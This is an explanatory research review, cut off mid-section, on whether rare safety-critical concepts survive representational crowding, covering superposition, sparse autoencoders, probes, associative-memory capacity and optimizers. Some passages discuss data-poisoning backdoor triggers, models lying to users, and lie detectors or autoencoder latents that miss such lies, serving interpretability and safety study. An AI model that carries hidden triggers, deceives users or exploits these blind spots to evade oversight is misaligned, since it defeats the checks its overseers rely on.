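# Are rare safety-critical concepts lost or merged when a neural network's representations are crowded?

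## What would it mean for a network to lose or merge a rare concept?

Representational crowding occurs when a neural network must represent many concepts in limited room. A language model turns each piece of text into lists of numbers, and these lists have far fewer entries than there are people, places, chemicals, programming errors and other concepts for the model to distinguish. Rare concepts would seem to be most at risk of being lost or merged. Several safety-critical concepts are rare, including the recipe for a nerve agent, a secret phrase that switches a model into harmful behaviour, and a model's own deception of its user. It may even be good if crowding erases the recipe from the network, but if the network keeps it and only the researchers' tools fail to detect it, the model wrongly passes a safety check.

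### Features, directions and interference

The lists of numbers are the network's activations. At a given layer, for a given token (a word or a piece of one), the network computes a vector h with m entries, and m is the number of dimensions of that layer. Most research on the subject assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this m-dimensional space. A feature is then a property of the input, such as "written in French", that the network represents by a direction, and the activation is a weighted sum:

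h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value, which is zero when the feature is absent. The assumption has apparent exceptions (some models seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle), but most of the theory and nearly all of the tools depend on it.

Only m directions can stand at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so a network can give a direction to many more than m features if it tolerates some overlap. They call this superposition. The price is interference. Reading feature i means projecting h onto some readout direction v, and the result has two parts:

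v·h = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + the sum of (v·wⱼ)fⱼ over all other features j

The first part is the signal, and the second is cross-talk from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with v. The cross-talk stays tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King. Most tokens have nothing to do with him, so the feature that represents him seldom interferes with the others.

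### Two features in one dimension

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which a layer with one dimension stores two independent features. Each feature is present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0). The network stores the features in opposite directions, so the layer's value is h = f₁ − f₂.

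One way to read them back uses the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Take ReLU(h) as the estimate of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as the estimate of f₂. Both estimates are exact when neither feature is present and when only one is. They fail when both are present, because then h = 0 and the input looks empty. That happens with probability p², while the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance explained is

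R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.89, at p = 0.01 about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features grow sparser. A purely linear readout does much worse. Half the variance of h comes from each feature, and scaling or shifting h cannot separate them, so the best linear estimate of either feature explains exactly half its variance at every p. Sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of 2p², while using it only for f₁ and always predicting zero for f₂ gives an error of p, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

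The gap between the ReLU and linear readouts widens when the two features differ in frequency. Suppose the feature of interest occurs once in a thousand inputs and its partner once in ten. By the same algebra, the R² for the rare feature is about 0.90 with the ReLU readout and about 0.01 with the best linear readout. The ReLU readout's error on the rare feature comes almost entirely from how common the partner is.

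Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe need not mean that a feature is absent. However, their bound applies to predicting the feature's value. Many probes only classify the feature as present or absent, using a cut-off, which is itself a nonlinearity. In this tiny example, a classifier that labels the feature present whenever h exceeds one half does as well as the ReLU, but a cut-off is not guaranteed to do so with thousands of overlapping features.

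Whether a concept "fits" depends on how it is read. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities called capacity. The useful one for rare concepts is the number of features that a layer can hold and a specified decoder can read back to a specified accuracy. If up to k features are active at once, a layer needs a width that grows nearly as k² for a single linear map to read every combination. A width roughly proportional to k is enough if the decoder solves a new optimisation problem for each input. In both results, the total number of features enters only through a logarithm, so the required width depends less on how many concepts exist than on how many are active together. These results assume well-designed arrangements of features, which training may not find.

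### Probes and dictionaries

Researchers can't read a trained language model's concept directions off its weights, so they estimate them. To build a linear probe, they label activations from texts with and without a concept, then fit a linear classifier to tell the two apart. A probe tests one concept, chosen in advance, and needs labelled examples, which are scarce for a rare concept. A probe can also succeed on a property that plays no part in the network's computation because, as Shi and colleagues note, even networks with random weights make many properties of the input linearly readable.

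A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary of candidate directions. The units of the dictionary are called latents, to keep them distinct from the features that they may or may not match. An encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion:

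zᵢ(h) = ReLU(uᵢ·h + aᵢ)

ĥ = b + z₁(h)d₁ + z₂(h)d₂ + …

The vectors uᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets aᵢ and b are what training adjusts. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises

L = average over the data of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises in proportion to how strongly each latent fires, and λ sets its weight. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is included because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking zᵢ and lengthening dᵢ. Their widest dictionary had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 fired on a token.

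Because this loss is an average, a latent that helps on only a millionth of the data lowers the loss by only a millionth of that help. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency largely determines whether it gets a latent. The loss also has no term for the network's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering the underlying structure is a separate goal that needs its own test.

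### Five fates of a rare concept

A researcher who searches a dictionary for a rare concept may find nothing for several reasons. Lamsiyah and colleagues list the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data and its encoder as possible causes. The network may also not represent the concept at all. The table sets out five cases and what a researcher would see in each when testing the model's behaviour, fitting a probe and inspecting a dictionary.

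| What happened | Behaviour | Probe | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network never learned the concept | Fails tasks that need it, under every kind of prompting | No better than on a control network | No latent for it |
| The network stores it, but interference makes it hard to read | Sound on simple inputs, worse when overlapping features are active | Linear readout weak, nonlinear readout better | A latent, if there is one, fires unreliably |
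| The network merged it with other concepts | Treats them all alike | Detects the group; no probe of any kind separates the members | One latent fires for the whole group |
| The network stores it, but it has no latent | Normal | Succeeds | No latent specific to it |
| It has a latent that fails to fire or has the wrong label | Normal | Succeeds | A latent exists, but is silent on some cases or responds to something else |

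The natural way to test whether a network learned a concept is to look at its behaviour. A correct answer that the model could not have guessed shows that it learned the concept, but a wrong answer or a refusal is only weak evidence that it did not, because developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge and a backdoor does not affect behaviour until its trigger appears. A failed probe is also weak evidence if it was trained on only a few dozen examples. Concluding that a network never learned a concept therefore requires both behavioural tests and probes to fail after a serious effort to find it.

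A better decoder can help with interference but not with merging. In the cleanest case of merging, two features have the same direction, so h contains only their sum, f₁ + f₂, and no method can recover which of the two was present. A model in that state might be unable to tell a request for a chemical weapon from a request for a pesticide, and would refuse both or answer both. Shi and colleagues give a mixed case, in which three features are placed in two dimensions at angles of 120°. A ReLU readout recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but when all three are present at equal strength they cancel to h = 0. An empty input gives the same vector, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Here the network keeps the concepts distinct but loses one combination of them. An earlier layer may still hold a distinction that a later layer has lost, so a claim that the network merged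 two concepts requires checking more than one layer.

When a latent fires for a whole group of concepts, the dictionary may have merged ones that the network represents separately, or the network itself may have merged them. If a probe on the same activations can separate the concepts, the dictionary merged them.

A network can store a concept that has no matching latent. Templeton and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their widest dictionary. They add that a combination of other latents may still reconstruct a concept that lacks its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone scanning the labels for "New York City" would find nothing, and scanning labels is much of what a human auditor can do with millions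 of latents.

An auditor may also find a latent that seems to represent a concept but doesn't fire when the concept appears. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) studied language models lying in a game of hidden roles and found that latents with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not fire during most of the lies. That result alone doesn't show whether the latents failed to fire on their own concept or had labels that overstated what they represent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this problem by testing latents without using labels. They gave a language model texts on which a latent fires, had it write similar ones, and checked whether the latent fired on those. Of 1,347 latents with high scores for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Most latents did well, but the test excluded rare ones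 because it covered only latents with at least 15 examples in two million tokens.

Never learning a concept, or merging it with another, is a failure of the network, whereas a missing, silent or mislabelled latent is a failure of the method used to read the network. Interference is hard to assign to either, because the network's next layer also applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity to its input. A feature that can't be recovered this way may be as hard for the network to use as it is for a researcher to find.

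### Rare in which data?

Whether a concept is rare depends on which text is counted. Model frequency is how often the concept occurs in the language model's training data, and it affects whether the network learns the concept. Dictionary frequency is how often the concept occurs in the sparse autoencoder's training data, and it affects whether the concept gets a latent. Templeton and colleagues could not say which of the two drove their results, because their dictionaries and their model had very similar training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, separates the two by training dictionaries on different data for the same model. It tested whether the dictionaries could rebuild the model's "refusal direction", a direction tied to declining a request, from a few latents. Dictionaries trained on web text failed, and one trained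 on chat data did better. Because the model was the same throughout, the web-text dictionaries did not fail because the network lacked the concept.

The remaining frequency is how often a concept comes up in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in a test of a thousand queries, but would appear about a thousand times a day in a model that processes a billion queries daily.

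Safety-critical concepts differ in where they are rare. Dangerous knowledge, such as how to synthesize a toxic chemical, may appear in few documents in any training set, and ordinary users seldom ask for it. But attackers ask for it deliberately, so requests can rise suddenly.

Triggers are an extreme case. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes models whose pretraining data contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned samples, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Whether such attacks worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples and much less on their share of the data. A network can therefore learn a trigger even at a very low model frequency, while the clean text used to train a dictionary might not contain the phrase at all.

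It is harder to say whether deception is rare, because the word covers several concepts. Deception is common as a topic in novels, court reports and political news, but a model's own lie to its user is a different concept. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for deception, power-seeking, backdoors and biological weapons, caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Even the model's own lies may not form a single concept. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe-based detector separated truthful answers from lies prompted by an inserted instruction almost perfectly, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. On lies that the models produced without such an instruction, it scored 0.53 to 0.72. These uninstructed lies were also rarer, making up 271 of 2,979 deceptive test responses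 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. If the training data had a similar mix, the detector may have had too few examples to learn from, which would leave open whether the network represents the two kinds of lie differently.

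## What does the theory of associative memory predict for rare items?

A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its weights hold an association between the two. An associative memory stores such pairs and returns the output when given the input. In its simplest form, it is a single matrix of weights in which all the pairs are added together. Mathematicians can work out which pairs such a matrix will return, but nobody can yet do this for a whole language model. This theory concerns crowding among pairs stored in the weights, whereas the last section covered features that overlap in a layer's activations.

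*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) studies the case relevant to rare items, where some pairs occur far more often than others. It treats the matrix as a model of the inner layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

### A matrix full of pairs

The model has N inputs and M outputs, and each input x has one correct output f(x). Many inputs can share an output, as they would if the inputs were countries and the outputs were continents. Input frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the x-th most common input occurs with a probability p(x) proportional to x^(−α). When the Zipf exponent α is larger, rare inputs make up a smaller share of the data.

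Every input has a random vector e(x), and every output has a random vector u(y) of length one. Both have d entries, where d is the width of the layer. The memory stores a pair as an outer product, a d-by-d matrix that turns e(x) into a multiple of u(f(x)), and it adds all the pairs together:

W = Σₓ q(x) · u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

The weight q(x) sets how strongly the memory stores input x. To look up x, the model computes We(x), takes its inner product with every output vector, and returns the output with the highest score.

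### The recall condition

Looking up x gives

We(x) = q(x)‖e(x)‖² u(f(x)) + the sum of q(x′)(e(x′)·e(x)) u(f(x′)) over all other inputs x′

The entries of e(x) are random with variance one, so ‖e(x)‖² is close to d and the correct output scores about d·q(x). Everything else in the scores is interference. The inner product of two different input vectors can be positive or negative and is typically about √d in size.

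Now take a wrong output y. Every stored input x′ whose answer is y adds a term of about √d·q(x′) to y's score, with a random sign. Terms with random signs add up in squares, so the score of y has a typical size of √(d·Q), where Q is the sum of q(x′)² over the inputs whose answer is y. The correct output wins if d·q(x) exceeds √(d·Q), or equivalently if d·q(x)² exceeds Q. The most dangerous competitor is the commonest output. If it is the answer for a share p* of the data, and the weights take no account of the outputs, it collects about the same share of the total squared weight ‖q‖². The memory therefore recalls x if

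d·q(x)² > p*·‖q‖²

Cabannes and colleagues prove that this is the right condition up to constants and logarithms.

The frequency of x affects the condition only if the storage rule makes q(x) depend on frequency. A rare item stored as strongly as a common one is exactly as easy to recall. Recall of a common item can also fail if the memory stores too much else.

### Three storage rules

A memory could weight each pair by its frequency, weight all pairs equally, or keep only the P most common pairs and weight those equally. The table gives each rule's error, which is the share of queries it answers wrongly when queries occur at their natural frequencies. The last column applies the rules to an example with a Zipf exponent of 2, p* = 0.2 (for example, five equally common outputs) and d = 10,000.

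| Rule | Weight q(x) | Error as the width d grows (α > 1) | Items recalled in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency weighting | p(x) | Falls as d^(−(α−1)/2α) | About 15 |
| Equal weighting of everything | 1 | Near zero if d exceeds the number of inputs, large if d is much smaller | All of them or hardly any |
| Equal weighting with a cut-off | 1 for the P commonest, 0 for the rest | Falls as d^(−(α−1)) with P of order d | Of order 10,000 |

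For frequency weighting, q(x) is proportional to x^(−2) and ‖q‖² is the sum of x^(−4), about 1.08. The condition becomes x⁴ < 10,000/(0.2 × 1.08), or about 46,000, so x must be below 14.7. With equal weights on P items, ‖q‖² is P, and the condition is P < 10,000/0.2 = 50,000. The condition leaves out constants and logarithms that lower this figure. In their experiments, Cabannes and colleagues set the cut-off at d/8, which here would be 1,250 items. That is about eighty times as many as frequency weighting keeps.

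The average error reflects little of this difference. In the example, the fifteen most common items make up about 96 percent of all queries, so the frequency-weighted memory would score 96 percent on a test that sampled queries at their natural frequencies, even though it had lost every rarer item. Extra width barely helps because the number of items recalled grows as the fourth root of the width d. Recalling twice as many items takes sixteen times the width and 256 times as many weights.

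With equal weighting and no cut-off, interference instead causes errors on common and rare items alike once the matrix holds too many pairs. The cut-off avoids this by leaving out the rarest items entirely. Cabannes and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights improves on its error law in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

A rare item can also be missing because it never appeared in training. With T training examples, this adds an error that falls as T^(−(α−1)/α). Under the cut-off rule, this error equals the error from limited capacity when T is about d^α. In the case above, that is a hundred million examples, roughly the number needed to see the 10,000th item once. With less data, the memory has spare capacity, and rare items are missing only because they were not in the data.

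Word frequencies in real text fall more slowly than an exponent of 2 implies. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two standard text collections. They studied a model that predicts the next word through a layer of fixed random embeddings. Their results agree with the earlier laws when the exponent is above 1. Below 1, a layer much narrower than the vocabulary barely improves predictions, because uncommon words make up too much of the text.

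Under the recall condition, with an exponent of 0.944, a vocabulary of 50,257 and the same p* and d as before, frequency weighting would keep about 230 words and fail on more than half of all running text. That would produce a high training loss, so training on ordinary text strongly pushes the model away from pure frequency weighting. But facts and dangerous concepts need not follow the same exponent as words, and a concept that makes up a billionth of the text adds almost nothing to that pressure.

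### The optimiser decides which rule the network approximates

Nobody sets q(x) by hand in a real network. It results from the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors on training examples into changes in the weights. For the usual loss, cross-entropy, one training example of x changes W by approximately

step size × (1 − the probability the model gives to the correct answer) × u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

Gradient descent on a large batch adds up the weight changes from all the examples. An item that makes up a thousandth of the batch gets a thousandth of the total update, so the first step weights items by frequency. With one example per step, a rare item gets a full-sized update whenever it appears. Updates also shrink as the model becomes confident, so the weights for common items stop growing and those for rare items can catch up. Using an approximation for one-example steps, Cabannes and colleagues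 calculated that an item with frequency p(x) gets a weight close to p(x)^0.05 at a step size of 10, which is nearly equal weighting, and close to p(x) itself at a step size of 0.001.

When the memory is too small for its contents, storing a new pair with a large step tends to overwrite old ones. Large steps can also make the training of large models unstable, and large batches are needed to use hardware efficiently. Smaller steps and large batches both push plain gradient descent towards the rule that loses most of the tail.

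Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, counteracts this by rescaling each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Its simplest version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient changes a weight as much as a large one. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient descent reduces the loss more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones, and that this problem is less severe with Adam and sign-based methods. Cabannes and colleagues found that Adam also lowered the error of their matrix memory with large batches.

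Muon, a newer optimiser, works on the gradient matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and Muon sets all these strengths to one before updating the weights. If the vectors of different pairs are perpendicular, each pair has its own direction in the gradient, with a strength proportional to its frequency, so Muon gives rare and common pairs equal weight. Adam equalises individual entries of the matrix instead. Each entry mixes contributions from many pairs, so the common pairs can still determine its sign.

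*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast each item is learned in this perpendicular case. Under gradient descent, the loss on item j after t steps is proportional to 1/(p(j)·t), so an item a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as many steps to reach the same loss. Under a simplified Muon without momentum, the loss on every item falls exponentially at the same rate.

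Perpendicular pairs don't interfere, so crowding doesn't cause the lag under gradient descent. A network with ample room can still lack a rare item because training stopped too early. The product p(j)·t is also proportional to the number of times the item has appeared in training, whatever its share of the data. This fits the earlier poisoning experiments, where the success of a hidden trigger depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

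#### Tests on a language model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested whether the effect appears in a working transformer. They generated biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, with details such as birthday and employer, and varied how often each person appeared in training according to a power law. They trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about these people and scored the first token of each answer.

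All the optimisers reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, plain gradient descent with momentum did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did much better than Adam and learned faster. The model had about 800 parameters per person, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain the failures. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how soon different optimisers learn the rare people than about how many of them the model can eventually store.

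The team also tried Muon on parts of the network. Earlier work had identified a transformer's feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of its attention layers as associative memories. The query and key matrices decide where attention goes. On ordinary web text, after 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.924 with Adam throughout and 3.565 with Muon throughout. Using Muon on the memory matrices alone gave 3.586, which is 94 percent of the improvement, while using it on the query and key matrices alone gave 3.893. The biographies showed the same pattern for rare people. These results support the view that the simple matrix model describes something real in transformers, at least in small ones.

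Wang and colleagues' theory, like that of Li and colleagues, assumes perpendicular vectors. In support, they report that the angles between the vectors of 3,000 facts in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters are close to 90 degrees on average. But random vectors in a wide layer are also nearly perpendicular on average, and the sum of thousands of tiny overlaps causes interference in the recall condition.

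#### More pairs than dimensions

Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, removed the assumption. They used random vectors, Zipf frequencies, many more pairs than dimensions, and a different output for each input. One large-batch step of gradient descent recovers about d^(1/2α) items, the same power of d as under frequency weighting. One step of Muon recovers about d^(1+1/2α), or d times as many. With a frequency exponent α of 2 and a width d of 10,000, gradient descent would recover about 10 items and Muon about 100,000.

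These figures leave out logarithmic factors. In the proof for Muon, the factor is about 20,000 at this width, which is enough to cancel the advantage. Simulations with 100,000 items give better evidence of a practical advantage. In them, Muon stored far more items than gradient descent, and both methods scaled with the predicted powers of d.

Batch size limits Muon's gain over gradient descent. A batch of B examples rarely contains items beyond about rank B^(1/α), so both optimisers recover about the same number of items when batches are small. Larger batches stop helping gradient descent at about √d examples, or 100 in this case, but keep helping Muon up to a far larger size.

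The difference between gradient descent and Muon shrinks over many steps. Kim and colleagues approximate training by assuming that items drop out of the gradient once the model has learned them, so the next most frequent items dominate it. Under this approximation, the model stores the items above a frequency cut-off, which falls steadily as training continues. At an exponent of 2, gradient descent takes five steps to learn d^(5/4) items, while Muon takes one. With further steps, both approach about d² items.

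This comparison favours gradient descent, because it lets the step size grow as d_t^α, where d_t is the number of items the optimiser is about to recover. With α = 2, the step size would have to grow to around a hundred million times its starting scale to reach the 10,000th item. With a fixed step size, as in the analysis by Li and colleagues, the rarest items would take much longer to recover.

### How many pairs fit at all?

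Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, attribute the difference between the d² figure and the earlier finding of about d items to the outputs. A d-by-d matrix can store about d² pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, if every input has its own output, but may store as few as d if many inputs share a few outputs. With five outputs, the model's answer depends on W only through five scores. Each score uses d numbers computed from W, so only 5d numbers affect the answer, however many weights the matrix has. Storing whether each substance is toxic or harmless therefore takes a larger matrix than storing the same number of facts that each have their own answer.

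Two groups have since found the exact limit for the case of separate outputs. The heuristic argument is short. The correct output still scores about d. Each of the n stored pairs now adds only about 1 to a wrong output's score, because the input vectors and the output vectors must both overlap. The n random terms add up to about √n, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2n log n). Setting this equal to d gives

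n log n / d² = 1/2

In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) derived this limit for a simplified problem in which each input competes against its own separate set of outputs. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved it for the original problem. As the width grows, the probability that some matrix recalls every pair approaches one below the limit and zero above it.

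Barnfield and colleagues prove that a plain sum of outer products works when d² is more than 8n log n, whereas the best matrix requires only 2n log n. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the best matrix does better because it raises each correct score just above the strongest competitor, while the plain sum raises some correct scores much more than necessary and others too little.

For a width of 10,000, the limit is about 3.3 million pairs. The older and better-known limit, for the Hopfield network, is about 0.14d patterns, or 1,400 at this width. However, a Hopfield network must reproduce a whole pattern of d bits, while the newer memory only has to pick the right output from a list of n. The limits are closer when measured in bits of information per weight, at roughly 0.14 for the Hopfield network and 0.72 for the newer memory.

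The limit applies equally to all pairs, so a matrix that still has room doesn't have to lose the rare ones. Beyond the limit, the loss can be gradual. Barnfield and colleagues studied a weaker goal, in which the correct output need only rank near the top. By their formula, a matrix of width 10,000 could hold about 12 million pairs and still rank nearly every correct output in the top 1 percent, which is a list of more than 120,000 candidates. A later layer might use other clues to narrow the list, but otherwise a person questioning the model would see a wrong answer.

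Transformers have many matrices, with nonlinear steps between them. Nichani and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with m hidden units can store about m·d pairs, which is again proportional to its number of weights. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can do nearly as well on a synthetic fact-recall task. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that gradient descent reaches this scaling in some settings. How much knowledge real language models hold per parameter has to be measured.

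### Does the tail disappear or merge?

With random embeddings, the theory predicts omission. Each input keeps its own vector e(x), however rare it is, so two rare inputs never become identical, but the matrix fails to map them to their outputs. Interference then determines the answer, which under frequency weighting is often the output of a very common item. The outputs alone could suggest that the model had confused a rare concept with a common one, although another layer could still distinguish the inputs.

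A rare item that a memory fails to recall may still be stored in it. A cut-off memory contains nothing about the items it drops, but a frequency-weighted memory contains its rare pairs too faintly for the ordinary readout. The comparison by Kim and colleagues shows that the ordinary readout can miss many stored items. Gradient descent and Muon start from the same gradient matrix, and Muon recovers many more items from it just by amplifying its weak directions. In the terms of the previous section, the rare pairs in such a matrix are hard to read because of interference, and a different readout might recover some of them.

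Real concepts don't have random vectors, and related ones tend to have similar vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate the interference that comes from limited width from the interference that comes from similarity. Their memory expands each input into R random features and stores all pairs equally. The cosine between the value it returns for item i and the correct value (1 means a perfect match) is approximately

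1/√(1 + (N − 1)/R + Sᵢ)

Here N is the number of stored pairs and Sᵢ is the sum of the squared similarities between input i and all the others. A larger R shrinks the middle term but does not change Sᵢ. If the inputs are dissimilar, about nine features per pair are enough for a cosine of 0.95. If ten other inputs each have a similarity of 0.5 to input i, then Sᵢ is 2.5 and the cosine can't exceed 0.53, however large R is. The formula closely matched retrieval in tests on photographs and medical scans, but Zhang and colleagues did not test language models.

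Similarity to a common item harms recall of a rare one more if the storage rule also favours common items. Suppose a memory stores a rare pair with weight 1 and a common pair with weight 100, and the two inputs have a similarity of 0.3. Looking up the rare input then returns a mix of one part its own answer to thirty parts the common one's. This could happen to a nerve agent that resembles a widely discussed pesticide, and at that layer the result would be hard to distinguish from a merger of the two concepts.

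Training can also change the embeddings, which relaxes the limits considerably. When Cabannes and colleagues trained the embeddings, a memory of width 2 learned 100 inputs with five outputs without error. With random embeddings, it would have needed a width of about 100. Training moved all the inputs that shared an output to nearly the same place. In the idealised version of this solution, e(x) equals u(f(x)), and the error depends on how common the outputs are rather than how common the inputs are. A rare input with a common output is then safe from being lost, but the memory has merged it with every other input that has the same output.

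This merging depends on whether concepts share outputs, rather than on how rare they are. It does no harm if the task never requires telling the concepts apart. Cabannes and colleagues think the extreme form is unrealistic in a transformer, where many parts of the network use the same embeddings for different purposes. Nichani and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed for a similar reason, since they can't be reshaped to suit a single matrix. Rarity could still matter indirectly. If a nerve agent and a pesticide have the same continuation in nearly all the training text, only the few passages that treat them differently train the network to keep their vectors apart.

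## Which features share dimensions, and how much does the sharing harm a rare one?

The capacity of a weight matrix limits how many associations a network can store. Activations have a separate limit, because a layer must represent every feature of the current input in the same m dimensions. Researchers can't yet list all the features of a real language model, so they study this limit in toy models, small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose.

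### Ignored, shared or separate

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass a list of n feature values through a layer with m dimensions and rebuild the list on the other side. Each feature is absent (value 0) with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The layer's activation h is again the sum of the feature vectors wᵢ, each weighted by its feature's value, and the network reads each feature back as

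estimate of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ and the biases bᵢ to minimise the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance. Importance represents how much the feature would help a real network with its task, which may differ greatly from how much it matters to people. The name of a nerve agent matters to a safety auditor, but it helps predict very few words of ordinary text.

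A network with two dimensions for five features of differing importance stored more of the features as they became sparser. When every feature was always present, the two most important features got a dimension each and the network ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions and ignored the least important. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A feature could be ignored, share dimensions with others or have a dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

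To isolate the effect of rarity, Elhage and colleagues gave five features equal importance, had each occur in 5 percent of inputs, and then made one rarer. At first, the pentagon formed by the feature vectors only deformed, as the other four corners moved into the rare feature's space. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution arranged the other four vectors in two opposite pairs and shrank the rare feature's vector to zero, so no decoder could recover the feature. The factor of 2.5 applies only to this tiny case, but the experiment shows that a network can drop a feature that is only a few times rarer than its competitors.

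Training doesn't always find the best arrangement of features. Gradient descent had trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so the team trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Developers of a large language model can't repeat training this way, so a feature might be missing even when storing it would have lowered the loss.

### How much of a dimension does a feature get?

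Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's share of the layer by its capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon and 0 for an ignored feature. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most m, so they can treat training as dividing a total capacity of m among the features.

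Suppose that giving a feature more capacity always lowers the loss, but by less and less. At the allocation with the lowest loss, a little more capacity for any feature that shares dimensions must lower the loss by the same amount, λ. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets no capacity if the first small amount would lower the loss by less than λ, and it gets a whole dimension if the last small amount still lowers the loss by more than λ. If each addition instead lowers the loss by more than the one before, sharing is never optimal, and every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

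Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly which features share dimensions in a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. A feature can share only if its kurtosis, k, is above 3. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is present with probability p and then takes a random value from a range centred on zero, k = 9/(5p), so features present more than 60 percent of the time never share. Sparser features share if their importance lies between a lower limit of 2λ/(k − 1) and an upper limit of λ. At p = 0.01, the upper limit is about 90 times the lower one, so features of much lower importance than λ can still share.

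Crowding raises λ, so a feature must be more important to be represented at all. Take a layer with 100 dimensions and 1,000 features that each occur in 1 percent of inputs, where all but one are equally important. By the formula of Scherlis and colleagues, training ignores the remaining feature if it is less than about 10 percent as important as each of the others. With 10,000 features in the same 100 dimensions, the cut-off rises to about 53 percent.

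However, capacity takes no account of differences in frequency. It equals the share of a feature's variance explained by the simple readout wᵢ·h, but only if all the features have the same variance. If the features are uncorrelated and feature j has variance sⱼ, the same algebra gives

Rᵢ² = ‖wᵢ‖⁴sᵢ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²sⱼ

In the earlier example of an opposite pair, one feature appears in a tenth of inputs and the other in a thousandth. Both have a capacity of 1/2, even though a linear readout recovers almost nothing of the rare one.

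### The cost of an overlap runs both ways

Suppose features i and j are independent, take the value 0 or 1, and occur with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. Their vectors have length one and overlap c = wᵢ·wⱼ. Reading each feature along its own direction gives

reading of i = fᵢ + c·fⱼ

reading of j = fⱼ + c·fᵢ

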